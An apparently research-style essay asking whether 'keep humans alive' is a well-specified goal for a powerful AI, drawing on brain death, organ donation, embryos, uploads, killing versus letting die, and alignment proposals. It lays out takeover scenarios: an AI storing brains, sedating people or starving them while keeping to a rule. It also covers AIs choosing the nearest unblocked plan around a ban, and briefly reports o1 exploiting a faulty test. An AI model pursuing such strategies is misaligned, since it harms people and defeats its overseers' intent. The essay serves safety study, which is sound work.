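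Terri Schiavo, whose case Yudkowsky used in his essays, could breathe without a machine, so she was legally alive everywhere. Her husband and her parents fought each other in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube, but the judges had to decide what she would have wanted, not whether she was alive. She died in March 2005, 13 days after the tube was removed. Her husband chose a gravestone that gives 1990, when her heart stopped and her brain went without oxygen, as the year she "departed this earth", and 2005 as the year she was "at peace".

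By Veatch's criterion, 1990 is the correct date. But *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* points out that no society has accepted that permanently unconscious patients are already dead. In 1994 a task force of American medical societies estimated that 10,000 to 25,000 adults in the United States were in a vegetative state. An AI that adopted Veatch's criterion would have no reason to keep those people alive.

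It would also need to be sure who was unconscious. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported tests on 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. When asked to imagine an action such as playing tennis, 60 of them produced brain activity that suggested they were following the instruction. Such results can change which side of Veatch's line a patient falls on, but they can't show that the line is in the right place.

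### Restarting a donor's circulation

Doctors now use the circulatory criterion to declare death for roughly half of deceased organ donors in the United States. The share rose from 36.1% in 2023 to 49.2% in 2025, or about 8,000 people, according to *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees transplants. These donors are usually patients whose families have decided to withdraw life support. After the heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes to make sure it doesn't restart by itself, then declare death.

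A heart that stopped a few minutes ago can often be restarted, so its stopping isn't strictly irreversible. Many doctors instead call the stopping permanent, meaning that the heart won't restart by itself and nobody is going to restart it. Suppose two patients are in the same physical state two minutes after their hearts stopped. One has refused resuscitation, and a team is about to resuscitate the other. If permanence is the test for death, only the patient who refused may be dead, and the difference depends entirely on what other people intend to do.

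The procedure described on the agency's page makes the problem worse. Minutes after the declaration of death, surgeons connect the donor to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs to keep them healthy. They clamp the vessels that lead to the head to stop the blood from reaching the brain. OPTN/SRTR, the annual data report of the US transplant system, estimates that surgeons restored circulation to the chest as well as the abdomen in 279 donors in 2024, up from 182 in 2023. The report inferred these numbers from the time between the declaration of death and the removal of organs.

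NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) covers a dispute over surgeons restoring circulation in donors declared dead before taking their organs. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, says that a person is dead by the circulatory criterion only if nobody will try to restore circulation, so she thinks the surgeons are taking organs from people who are no longer dead. Raymond Lynch of the federal agency considers the procedure ethical, and safe if surgeons do it properly.

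Sometimes the clamps fail. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) confirmed reports of blood reaching donors' brains, but called them extremely rare. In HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, the network's president later advised surgeons not to give donors paralysing drugs, which could hide signs of life. The president also advised them to return any donor who showed such signs to the hospital's care. The network's first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on December 6, 2026, tells surgeons to cut the vessels to the brain as well as clamp them.

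Ross and Lynch both know that the pump restores circulation to part of the donor's body, but they disagree about whether that makes the declaration of death false. Better monitoring can't settle this disagreement, though it can show whether blood has reached the donor's brain.

### Embryos and altered descendants

A five-day-old embryo is alive and has human DNA, but it has no nerve cells. People on both sides of the abortion debate can accept these facts and still disagree about whether the embryo is a human being in the sense that matters.

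The criteria for death are little help here. Joffe and colleagues point out that if being alive required a working brain, an early fetus would be dead, even though it is growing and maintaining itself. They describe two views of what a human being is. One is that each of us is essentially a person, with a mind, in which case none of us was ever an early fetus and none of us could survive in a permanent vegetative state. The rival view, animalism, is that each of us is an organism, and being a person may be only a phase of its life.

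Embryos are the hard case with the largest numbers today. The World Health Organization estimates that there are about 73 million induced abortions a year, more than the number of deaths from all causes after birth. Clinics also store large numbers of frozen embryos. Alabama's supreme court ruled in February 2024 that these were children under the state's wrongful death law, and within weeks the legislature protected fertility clinics from liability. Natural causes also end a large share of pregnancies within weeks of fertilisation, so an AI that counted embryos as human and had to prevent every human death would treat pregnancy as one of its most urgent problems.

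Descendants with heavily edited genes are still imaginary. The three Chinese children whose genomes the scientist He Jiankui edited before birth are human by any standard. But suppose each generation changed a few more genes, until people after 10,000 years had gills, never slept and couldn't have children with anyone alive today. They would be our descendants and might still enjoy our books. A biologist who defined a species by interbreeding would call them a different species, while someone who cared mainly about descent or culture might still call them human. Even if we knew every gene, we couldn't identify the generation in which humanity ended, just as we can't identify the first human from fossils.

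### When a person and a body separate

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented several cases to separate the survival of a person from the survival of a body. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a machine that scans his brain and body on Earth, destroys both, and sends the data to Mars. Another machine there builds an exact copy from new matter. The copy remembers Parfit's childhood and carries on with his plans.

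In a second version, the scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He can talk to his copy on Mars, who promises to finish his book. Many people who would happily have used the original machine feel differently about this one because they can picture the man on Earth waiting to die, even though the man on Mars is the same in both versions.

Parfit also imagines surgeons dividing his brain and putting one half into the body of each of his two identical brothers. He supposes that either half could support his whole mind. If only one transplant worked, most people would say that he had survived. If both worked, two people would wake up with his memories, and he couldn't be identical to both. But it would be strange to say that he had died, since either transplant alone would have seemed to save him.

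He concluded that once people know exactly what happened to the body and the mind, there may be nothing more to discover. He compared the question to asking whether a club that closes and reopens years later with the same name and rules is the same club. In his view, what matters is that someone has the right psychological connections to him, whether or not that person is him.

Uploads raise the same questions, though nobody has uploaded a person yet. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital copy would be death, and 27% towards the view that the person would survive. Neuroscientists could find out whether the upload had the right memories, and perhaps one day whether it was conscious, but philosophers could still disagree about whether the original person had survived.

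Counting uploads is also difficult. Suppose an AI makes a thousand copies of one person and later deletes all but one. The AI has killed 999 people if each running copy is a separate person, but nobody if a person is a pattern that can run in several places. A goal of keeping a certain number of humans alive could be very easy to satisfy or very easy to violate, depending on which view the AI assumes.

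### Killing and letting die

Some people think killing is worse than letting die, and others think the difference has no moral importance in itself. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), the philosopher James Rachels described two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and goes under, and Jones watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith.

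Even so, almost everyone can say which man killed the boy. People who accept Rachels's view and people who reject it can classify both cases the same way, which suggests that the distinction doesn't depend on its moral importance. An AI with a goal of not killing could understand the distinction perfectly and still let someone die, as Jones did.

Philippa Foot tried to state the distinction between killing and letting die in terms of causes. On her account, an agent kills by starting a fatal sequence of events or keeping it going, and lets die by allowing a sequence already under way to continue. In one of her examples, a driver is hurrying to save five people from drowning. The driver may pass someone else who needs help and leave them to die, but may not run over a person trapped on the road to reach the five.

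Foot's account works well until the agent removes something that is keeping a person alive. If a doctor switches off a ventilator at the patient's request, courts say that the disease caused the death. If a nephew switches it off so that he can inherit, courts call it murder. The same things happen inside the patient's body in both cases, but only the doctor had a right to switch off the ventilator, so "killed" depends here on social rules as well as physical causes.

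Hospitals face this problem every day, since many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. The brain criterion was partly meant to avoid it. Clinton notes that it let doctors turn off ventilators without seeming to kill anyone, and let surgeons remove organs from donors who were already dead. The people who redefined "alive" were therefore also deciding what would count as killing.

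### Deaths without an obvious killer

A factory might release smoke that raises the risk of death by one in 100,000 for each of a million people. About ten of them will die because of it, but nobody can tell which ten, because the same illnesses kill many others in the area. The World Health Organization attributes around seven million deaths a year to air pollution, and hardly any lead to a homicide trial. Better science could change that estimate, but it would rarely identify a victim, and it couldn't establish how large a risk someone has to impose before a death counts as a killing.

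Time also weakens the connection between an injury and a death. English law used to treat a death as homicide only if it happened within a year and a day of the injury. Parliament abolished the rule in 1996, after medicine became able to keep badly injured people alive for longer. The limit was a convenient cut-off in an age when doctors could seldom prove the cause of a later death, and no fact about injuries made it the natural one.

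Deaths from the loss of land or food are the closest precedents for what might happen if an AI took over the planet's resources. As many as three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had not been unusually short of food, and that rural labourers starved because wartime prices had risen far beyond their wages. Historians still disagree about how much blame belongs to the British government, local officials and traders who hoarded rice. We can learn from documents who knew about the famine and who could have sent food, but that doesn't settle whether a trader who held back a sack of rice killed anybody.

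International law covers some of these deaths. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, depriving people of food or medicine can amount to extermination if it is calculated to destroy part of a population. An AI could starve people by covering farmland with solar panels without planning their deaths. If it had learned the concept of extermination from that statute, it could conclude that it had exterminated no one. Under other definitions of killing, such as causing a foreseeable and avoidable death, it would have killed them.

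### Several natural concepts of "alive"

Disagreement over such cases might show that values determine the boundary, as Yudkowsky argued with his example of two poisons. The history of brain death partly supports this view. The Harvard committee wanted to free hospital beds, surgeons needed organs, and the President's Council kept its conclusion when the biological argument for it had to change.

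But these motives may explain only which concept people chose. Experts on brain death mostly agree that a brain-dead patient's heart beats, that the patient can't breathe without help, and that wounds heal. Permanent loss of consciousness predicts that a patient will never speak again, and loss of circulation predicts that the body will decay. Both are useful concepts with natural causes behind them. The experts could be arguing about which of several natural concepts the law should call "death".

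Roelofs proposed something like this in 1978. According to Clinton, Roelofs distinguished the conceptual question of whether brain-dead patients really are dead from the practical question of whether doctors should treat them as dead. He thought doctors could answer the practical question and leave the conceptual one to philosophers.

Nowak and Stencel (2022) point out in *How many ways can you die?* that most bioethicists define death as the end of an organism and assume that biologists agree on what an organism is. But biologists use many definitions of "organism" for different kinds of research, and whether a brain-dead patient counts as dead depends on the definition.

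| What makes something one organism | Is a brain-dead patient on a ventilator still one? | What the definition implies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All of it grew from one fertilised egg | Yes | Identical twins are a single organism |
| It grew from one egg and its parts work together without artificial help | No | A conscious patient who depends on a pacemaker isn't one either |
| The immune system tolerates all its parts | Yes | Some gut bacteria are part of the person, while a transplanted kidney isn't |
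| It can reproduce | Only as something that needs outside machinery to do so, like a virus | Mules need a special exception |
| Its traits evolved to serve a common goal | It depends on whether medical equipment is allowed | DNA with no function isn't part of the person |

Nowak and Stencel conclude that if death is the end of an organism, there is no single correct answer to whether brain-dead patients are dead. They mention an attempt by the philosopher Ellen Clarke to reduce the definitions of "organism" to a single one based on evolution. Even if it succeeded, evolutionary theory would give no clear answer about these patients.

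The same idea explains uploads reasonably well, since "this body" and "this mind" are both natural concepts that have always gone together. It works less well for "killed", because the doctor and the nephew differ only in what social rules allow. An AI can learn those rules as facts about people, but the rules express what people value. The idea also can't supply a cut-off where change is gradual, as with the edited descendants or a slowly increasing risk from smoke.

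### Who chooses among them

If hard cases are mostly choices among natural concepts, that supports the view that human survival is a simple goal, because such choices take few bits to specify. Clarke had counted at least 13 concepts of an organism by 2010, and Nowak and Stencel think the number may since have doubled. Five bits are enough to choose among 32 concepts, which would cover even the doubled number. If "human" and "killed" each had as many candidates, 15 bits would be enough to choose a concept for each of "human", "alive" and "killed", which is fewer than it takes to pick "tree" out of a dictionary.

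The human concept of "alive" may take more bits than that to specify. American law doesn't use a single concept of death. The model act joins two with an "or", New Jersey allows exceptions, and neither rule settles the dispute over restarting a donor's circulation. Each exception adds bits. Still, a description of current practice would fit in a few pages, and the human writing used to train an AI would include most of it. The critics can't plausibly claim that specifying "alive" requires anything close to all of human morality.

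Biologists choose a definition of an organism to suit their research. An embryologist wants to follow what grows from an egg, and an immunologist wants to know what the body will attack. A survival goal is meant to protect something people care about, so its definition of a human has to depend on what that is. A world model may contain every candidate definition and a record of which ones people have used, without showing which one to apply where people disagree. The information about values that is still needed takes few bits, but one wrong bit could decide whether the AI has to preserve bodies or may replace them with uploads.

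An AI could sometimes avoid choosing between the candidate concepts. It could refuse to kill anyone who is alive under any of them, and count people as kept alive only if they are alive under all of them. It would then leave brain-dead patients on their ventilators, and it couldn't claim to have saved people by scanning their brains and destroying their bodies. This rule would give acceptable results in most of the medical cases, although it would tie up some hospital beds and prevent some organ donations. It would be far more controversial for embryos, particularly if the AI had to prevent deaths as well as avoid causing them.

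Somebody would also have to decide which concepts belong on the list. Henrietta Lacks died of cancer in 1951, but laboratories around the world still grow cells from her tumour. If everything that grew from one fertilised egg is a single organism, then Lacks is still alive, and an AI that used this concept could count all of humanity as alive if it kept some of each person's cells growing in dishes. Almost everyone would remove this concept from the list, but not because it is bad biology, since embryologists have used it for well over a century.

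## Whether a powerful AI would end up in the hard cases

Hard cases are rare today. Even permanently unconscious patients make up only about one American adult in 10,000, and nobody lives on only as cells in a dish, because nobody has wanted to make that happen. An AI that faced only the cases that arise without it could misjudge all the hard ones and still be right about nearly everyone, but an AI that controls the planet can also create hard cases.

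A commenter on natural abstractions argued that an AI will learn the concept "tree", but that this may not help if avoiding a disaster depends on whether a palm is a tree. Someone replied that a natural concept is a cluster of similar things, without an exact line around it. The commenter accepted this but suspected that a cluster with many dimensions has a very large boundary, and that most of the danger lies there.

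Geometry partly supports this suspicion. Only 2% of a flat disc lies in the outermost hundredth of its radius, but for a ball the share is 63% in 100 dimensions and over 99.99% in 1,000. If "alive" depends on hundreds of measurements, most of the possible examples could be near its edge. Most actual people are still near the middle, because bodies that work have a lot in common. An AI that built or altered bodies could move them away from the middle, but it would need a reason to, most obviously to save resources.

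### An example with stored brains

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an AI has to keep eight billion people "alive" using as little power as possible. Its concept of "alive" gives a score of 1.0 to a person living an ordinary life and 0.6 to a brain that a machine preserves without a body. An ordinary life uses 100 watts and a preserved brain uses 0.1 watts.

If the AI counts anything that scores at least 0.5 as alive, both options are acceptable, and it stores all eight billion brains because that takes 0.8 gigawatts instead of 800. With a threshold of 0.99, only ordinary life is acceptable, so people keep their bodies.

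It makes no difference how rare stored brains were in training. Suppose there was one for every million people, and the AI wrongly counted stored brains as alive. It would have been right 99.9999% of the time in training. If it later stored everyone's brain, the same concept would make it wrong about everyone.

A high threshold has problems of its own. If 1% of people scored below 0.99 because they were newborn, paralysed or in a coma, the AI would get no credit for keeping those 80 million people alive. The AI might also find a design that nobody had thought of, which passed the threshold with a score of 0.995 and used less power than a person.

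### How strong the pull is

A human body runs on about 100 watts, and the Sun's output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Humanity's share would be

(8 × 10⁹ × 100) / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

or two parts in a million billion. Growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it, but even if 99% were lost, the share would be only 2 × 10⁻¹³.

Leaving the Earth its sunlight would take far more energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky considered an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but being rich gives him no reason to pay. Even if he spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before making three billion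 purchases, and there are far more possible things to buy.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought an AI would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. He accepts that an AI could keep everyone's body going on 800 gigawatts if it wanted to. Christiano had argued in 2023 that an AI would gain so few resources by killing people that even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more. Both think sparing people would take very few resources, but they disagree about whether an AI would care at all.

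The example with stored brains can show how much care would be enough. Suppose the AI would give up w watts to have one more person with a score of 1.0, and proportionally less for lower scores. It prefers an ordinary life to a stored brain if

w − 100 > 0.6w − 0.1

which means that w has to be at least about 250 watts. If w is below about 0.17 watts, even storage isn't worth the power, and the AI lets everyone die. Anywhere between these values, it stores people's brains. The upper limit is about 1,500 times the lower one, so a weak preference could easily fall in this range.

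But 250 watts for each of eight billion people is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. An AI willing to devote a trillionth of that output to people could give each person about 48,000 watts. If w were that high, it would be nearly 200 times the level needed for the AI to choose ordinary life.

The concept matters as well as the strength of the preference. If a stored brain scores s, the AI chooses ordinary life when

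w > 99.9 / (1 − s)

An AI whose w is 48,000 watts would let people keep their bodies as long as storage scored below about 0.998 under its concept. If storage scored exactly 1, no preference would be strong enough to make it do so. Slight care can therefore make up for a somewhat wrong concept, but not for one that treats the two outcomes as equally good.

An AI that would use only a trillionth of the Sun's output for people wouldn't leave the Earth its sunlight, which is 450 times that amount. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt points out that an AI with a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. He has guessed elsewhere that living bodies would need at most about a thousand times the resources of uploads, so the example uses the top of his range. For that reason he expects shelters to matter more than forced uploading.

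One of Greenblatt's readers objected that having a slight preference for something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's budget on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents will just buy peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit money on apples. An AI might prefer an inhabited Earth to an empty one but prefer an extra galaxy to either. Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means a willingness to make small sacrifices when they're needed, and that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

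In the example, the reader is pointing out that w needn't rise as the AI gets richer. It would rise if the AI's other wants became less urgent once it had satisfied most of them, as people's often do. But if the AI always had an equally good use for the next watt, we couldn't tell from its wealth whether w was above 250.

### Maximising, maintaining and prohibiting

The form of an AI's goal also affects how often it has a reason to create hard cases. The table applies three possible forms to the same example.

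| Form of the goal | When the AI has a reason to create hard cases | What happens with stored brains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total score of living people | Whenever they give more score for the same resources | It stores everyone and makes trillions more |
| Keep everyone who is alive today alive | When they are cheaper or safer than ordinary life | It stores everyone if 0.6 counts as success |
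| Never kill anyone | When people are in the way of another plan | It stores the people in its way, if it doesn't count this as killing |

Giving stored brains a low score would not stop a strict maximiser from choosing them over ordinary lives. With 800 gigawatts, it could support eight billion ordinary lives at a score of 1 each, or maintain eight trillion stored brains at 0.6 each. The stored brains would score 4.8 trillion in total, compared with eight billion for the ordinary lives.

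An AI that only has to maintain a state gains nothing from extra people, but it might still store existing people to keep them safe. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI whose goal is for everyone alive today to be alive next year would fail if people went on living ordinary lives. It might succeed by keeping their brains in a well-guarded vault, so it could have a reason to store people even if energy were free. A looser goal, such as keeping death rates no higher than they are now, would remove most of that reason.

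Yudkowsky doubts that modest goals would stay modest. A lazy person with hard-working genies might find it easiest to let them do everything, and a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that isn't lazy. He also expects companies to keep training AIs to try harder, because those are the ones that solve difficult problems. His example is a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. o1 found a second fault, started the program itself and made it print the answer.

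The o1 case is good evidence that training can produce persistence. It is weaker evidence about an AI that has already met its goal, because o1 still had a task to finish. The argument about genies shows that a modest AI's goal might give it no reason to avoid building a maximiser, but not that the AI would build one.

A ban on killing has the advantage that an AI can obey it by leaving people alone. But if people are in the way of something else the AI wants, it may choose the nearest plan that the rule doesn't cover, as with a ban on confinement. For example, an AI that may not shoot farmers could fence off their land. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is named for this pattern. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the forbidden plan probably served the AI's goal well, which helps explain why the AI looks for a similar one.

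Such gaps become more dangerous as an AI searches through more plans. Suppose a ban misses one lethal plan in a million. It will almost certainly stop every lethal plan if the AI considers only ten, but if the AI considers a billion, about a thousand will get through. The AI will choose one of these if they serve its other goals better than the harmless plans do.

Even so, a rule may last longer than a weak preference. The reader who wrote about peaches noted that a long plan gives an AI many chances to change its mind. If it reconsidered 1,000 times whether to keep the Earth, with a 99.9% chance of keeping it each time, the Earth would have a 37% chance of surviving every review. An AI that treated killing as forbidden, and never weighed it against anything, wouldn't have this problem.

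### Drawing the concept narrowly

One proposed remedy is to give the AI a conservative concept, which covers known good examples and as little else as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates this with numbers. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit a rule, and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these examples, but it also includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is narrower still. A list of the four numbers would be narrowest, but it could never include a new example.

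The entry's main example is an AI that has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates them may not exclude poison. Showing the AI a burrito containing botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin or radioactive iodine. A narrow rule could exclude every poison, because none of the five good burritos was poisonous. A narrow concept of "alive" could exclude stored brains in the same way, even if no one had thought of them.

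Caution can apply to plans as well. To make a burrito, a conservative AI would buy ingredients and cook them rather than use molecular machines. It could also point out any unusual step and ask someone to check it.

A commenter on the entry compared this to training a classifier with a large penalty for false positives. Such a penalty wouldn't be enough for survival, because if the training data contain no stored brains, a concept that includes them makes no more mistakes in training than one that excludes them. The AI has to prefer narrow concepts even in cases the data don't cover.

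Arbital concedes that a very strong optimiser might find dangerous examples inside a narrow concept. In its example, an AI that had to produce smiles on real, happy human heads, using only familiar methods, might breed people through ordinary pregnancies and give them heroin. If the goal were human survival, the equivalent might be keeping everyone sedated in a hospital ward.

Using a narrow concept to decide whom the AI may kill would also be dangerous, because people with unusual bodies might fall outside it. As in the medical cases, the AI would need a stricter standard for judging success than for deciding whom it must spare. In the example, it might count only scores above 0.99 as success but refuse to kill anything that scored above 0.05.

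Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI instead treat the meaning of "burrito" as uncertain and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, which may differ from the most burrito-like thing it can imagine. Suppose an AI gives a 40% chance that "alive" means having a living body, 35% that it means having a working brain, and 25% that it means having a mind running somewhere. A healthy person counts as alive under all three definitions, while a brain-dead patient on a ventilator has a 40% chance of counting and an upload has a 25% chance. An AI that wanted to be as sure as possible that people were alive would therefore leave healthy people as they were.

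Yudkowsky replied that this might still lead to extremes. An AI that had seen stale burritos labelled as bad might remove every trace of staleness, whatever else that did to the burrito. Or it might learn how people judge burritos and then make a strange object that left them absolutely certain of their judgment. The approach also works only if the AI's list includes the right meaning. If the AI weighs its chance of being right against the resources needed, it can still prefer an option with a 25% chance that needs a thousandth of the resources.

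In a second comment, Christiano (2016) argued that developers might not need to work on conservative concepts separately. Suppose they have a judge that can recognise a good burrito if it has enough time. An AI that has learned the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn high marks by making only those, so ordinary training should encourage caution. If the judge checked only 1% of the burritos, it could use 50 times the resources on each that the AI used to make it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the AI seized control of the marks or used a poison unknown to the judge's builders.

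The survival fallback assumes that the AI has already taken control. The AI might keep the cautious habits it learned in training, but nobody could then check its work or correct it when those habits led to a wrong answer in a new case.

### Extending the concept to new cases

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the concrete coffins, wants AIs to extend their concepts sensibly to new cases. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 AXRP interview, he describes "model splintering", in which a goal's concepts break down because the AI's picture of the world has changed. Concept extrapolation means finding what should replace them.

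Sometimes an old concept has only one good successor. Relativity changed what physicists meant by energy, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. Temperature has at least two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how people feel heat and cold. "Alive" is probably more like temperature, because having a living body and having a running mind would both be reasonable successors if one existed without the other.

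Armstrong's group tested the idea on pictures of faces. In the first set, smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them and the others had "sad", so an AI could earn its reward by looking at either the expression or the word. When it later saw pictures in which the two disagreed, it was supposed to notice the change and produce both possible rules. An AI that did this with "alive" would notice that bodies and minds had separated and offer one rule based on bodies and another based on minds, but somebody would still have to choose between them.

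According to AXRP, Armstrong also thinks that no theory guarantees success or failure. He is encouraged by cases where people have extended moral ideas well. The people who wrote "all men are created equal" weren't thinking of votes for women, but he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other.

His recent work uses the name "value generalisation". In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), he expects optimising AIs to seek out strange edge cases of their goals, and doubts that anyone can define "human" precisely for every possible future, including those with hive minds and mixtures of people and language models.

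*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), a follow-up on putting the idea into practice, explains why this is harder than updating a scientific concept. Scientists abandoned vitalism, the idea that a special force animates living things, when it stopped being useful. An AI that has to prevent suffering can't abandon "suffering" in the same way, so it has to find a new definition. Armstrong wants to build systems that recognise when a new situation matters to people's values, work out which features are relevant, and keep checking their decisions.

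The evidence so far comes from much simpler problems. One of Armstrong's benchmarks was a set of photographs in which every picture of a tank came from a cloudy day, and a program called ACE learned to separate the tanks from the darkness. Armstrong also informally tested the concept of "human" on a version of Anthropic's Claude. He used the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken, but described the chicken as a small, pale, stupid fellow. Claude said the fellow was clearly human. Its concept of a human may have been good, but it didn't question the misleading description.

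Value generalisation is a weak part of a survival fallback because the fallback is for a world in which alignment has failed, and Armstrong thinks that solving value generalisation would amount to solving alignment. Partial progress might still help, since an AI that only noticed it had reached a hard case could leave people as they were. Armstrong also warns that the research would make AIs more capable, which could bring a takeover closer.

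### Boundaries and doubtful cases

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2022 that an AI could respect living things by respecting their boundaries. A cell has a membrane and a person has skin, and both control what gets in and out. If a boundary is intact, the outside world affects the inside only through it. Someone who knows the present state of the inside and the boundary should therefore learn nothing more about the inside's next state by looking at the world outside. Roughly, the size of a violation is

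I(inside next; outside now | inside now, boundary now)

where I is again mutual information. It is zero when the boundary holds. Conversation can change someone's mind without violating their boundary, because words reach the brain through the ears. A machine that cuts open the skull to scan the brain bypasses that control.

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, hopes that rules of this kind could help prevent a catastrophe without anyone having to specify everything people value. They are attractive for the survival goal because they don't depend on what counts as alive. An AI that respected people's boundaries wouldn't put their brains into storage against their will, even if stored brains scored 1 under its concept.

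A rule against crossing people's boundaries needs an exception for consent, because surgeons cross them to save lives, but unconscious patients can't consent. An AI that took the Earth's sunlight might keep to the rule while everyone starved, since starvation needn't break through anyone's skin. Bacteria, tumours and companies also have boundaries, and a fetus has one inside its mother's, so someone has to decide whose boundaries count. That brings back part of the question of what counts as "human".

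Treating every doubtful case as a person works for a rule against killing, but it works badly if the AI must also rescue people. Suppose a clinic is on fire, and a robot can save either a nurse or a freezer containing 1,000 embryos. If each embryo counts as a person, the robot saves the freezer. It would do the same if each embryo counted as a hundredth of a person.

Other agents could also exploit the rule. A rival AI could fill its computers with simulated minds, so that the first AI couldn't switch them off without breaking the rule.

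### Whether caution would stop people changing

If an AI's concept of "human" covered only people very similar to those alive today, it might exclude anybody who became different. An AI that also limited itself to familiar methods could never try a new drug against ageing, so it would have to let people die of old age even if its goal was to keep them alive.

The form of the goal matters here too. Suppose some people edit their genes until they no longer fit the AI's narrow concept of "human". If the AI has to keep every human alive, it counts each of them as a loss, so it has a reason to stop them. If it only has to avoid killing humans, it can let them change, but its rule no longer protects them afterwards.

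One solution is to apply the caution only to what the AI does. Anyone who counts as human now would still count after any change they chose for themselves, and so would their children. Greenblatt's definition of extinction makes a similar exception for informed choices. But the AI would have to distinguish a free choice from one it had engineered, and Soares's worry about a series of harmless-looking steps applies here too.

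Refusing all change would also cause problems. An AI that had frozen the meaning of "all men are created equal" in 1776 would have gone on excluding women. One commenter on Armstrong's work noted that modern morality would probably look bad to an ancient Egyptian, because we no longer worship Ra. The commenter wasn't sure how good people are at extending their values to new circumstances, or whether there was any general alternative to freezing those values.

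### An AI that takes "human" apart

An AI might not keep even a good concept after thinking hard about it. One reader of the exchange between Christiano and Soares argued that a powerful AI would break its concepts into parts and recombine them in a way that suited it better. Someone who loves their country's culture would probably change a great deal of it if they could rewrite every detail, and others who loved the original might find the result abhorrent. People who love animals might redesign them too, as with the artificial horses. An AI that valued humans might find that it really valued conversation and human faces, then build something that offered both and needed less food.

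The reader gave one exception, that most people wouldn't take their friends apart to make better ones. The reader thought people learned to care this way over thousands of years, as those who suffered from clumsy care objected to it. An AI would get much less of this feedback in training, so the reader expected it to care about people more the way people care about animals or cultures.

Understanding something's parts rarely makes the concept of the whole useless. Physicists know that a gas consists of molecules, but they still use the concept of temperature. Similarly, an AI that understood every cell in Anna's body would still find it useful to know whether she was alive. A participant in *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether "good" is a natural abstraction, goes further. They think that the most efficient way for an AI to become strategically capable involves learning basically all human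 concepts and making them more coherent, and that this makes alignment much easier.

A more coherent concept may not be the one people want. For example, an AI might replace the two legal criteria for death with a single rule about whether a mind is running somewhere, and that rule would permit uploading everyone.

An AI would also judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had. If it wanted humans to live, it would see replacing them with something else as a failure, however well the replacements suited its other preferences. The care for particular individuals that Christiano describes would give even stronger protection.

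This argument works only if the AI already cared about humans. If training had instead made it care about conversation and human faces, replacing people would fit its goals, and it would have no reason to resist the change. Two AIs could have the same concept of "human" and treat people equally well throughout training, yet act very differently once one of them could build companions that suited its goals better than people do.

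## Whether survival in the plain sense is enough

An AI could share the human concept of a living person, want there to be living people, and still do something terrible. It might keep everyone sedated in hospital wards, lock each person in a comfortable room for life, or breed a few hundred people as zoos breed rare animals while the rest die out. The people it kept would clearly be alive, so the AI would have met its goal. But that goal leaves out most of what the people who set it wanted for those living people.

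Defenders of the survival goal argue that "alive" is simple to specify because its meaning depends mostly on the structure of the world and little on human values. But a goal based on such a concept secures only bare survival. Designers could add that people must be free, healthy or able to refuse what the AI does to them. This would make the goal much more worth having, but each added condition might bring back the value judgements that the defenders hoped to avoid.

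### What being alive is worth by itself

In *Death* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that dying is bad for the person who dies because it takes away the goods of life, such as perception, desire, activity and thought. He doesn't count "mere organic survival" among these goods. Almost everyone, he says, would be indifferent between immediate death and a coma that starts now and ends in death twenty years later.

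Survey answers are mostly consistent with his view. In *Do chronic disease patients value generic health states differently*, 667 people without a chronic disease rated being unconscious at 11.8 out of 100 on average, and being dead at 9.4. On this view, permanent sedation would deprive people of almost everything that extinction would. Sedation would be different if people eventually woke up. Nagel notes that some people like the idea of being frozen for centuries, because it would feel like a sudden jump in an otherwise continuous life. But an AI whose only goal was to keep bodies alive would have no reason to wake anyone.

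People in locked rooms have much more to lose. In a passage added to a later version of the essay, Nagel argues that if you set aside everything that makes experience better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". A life can therefore be worth living even when its bad experiences somewhat outweigh its good ones. If he is right, an AI that kept people conscious would give them something valuable, even in captivity.

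Being awake and content might not be enough, however. Nagel imagines a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a happy baby, with a custodian who meets every need. The adult doesn't mind, but Nagel thinks he has suffered a severe misfortune, because of the difference between what he is and what he could have been. An AI that checked only how people felt from moment to moment would miss this misfortune, and adults in this condition might take few resources to look after.

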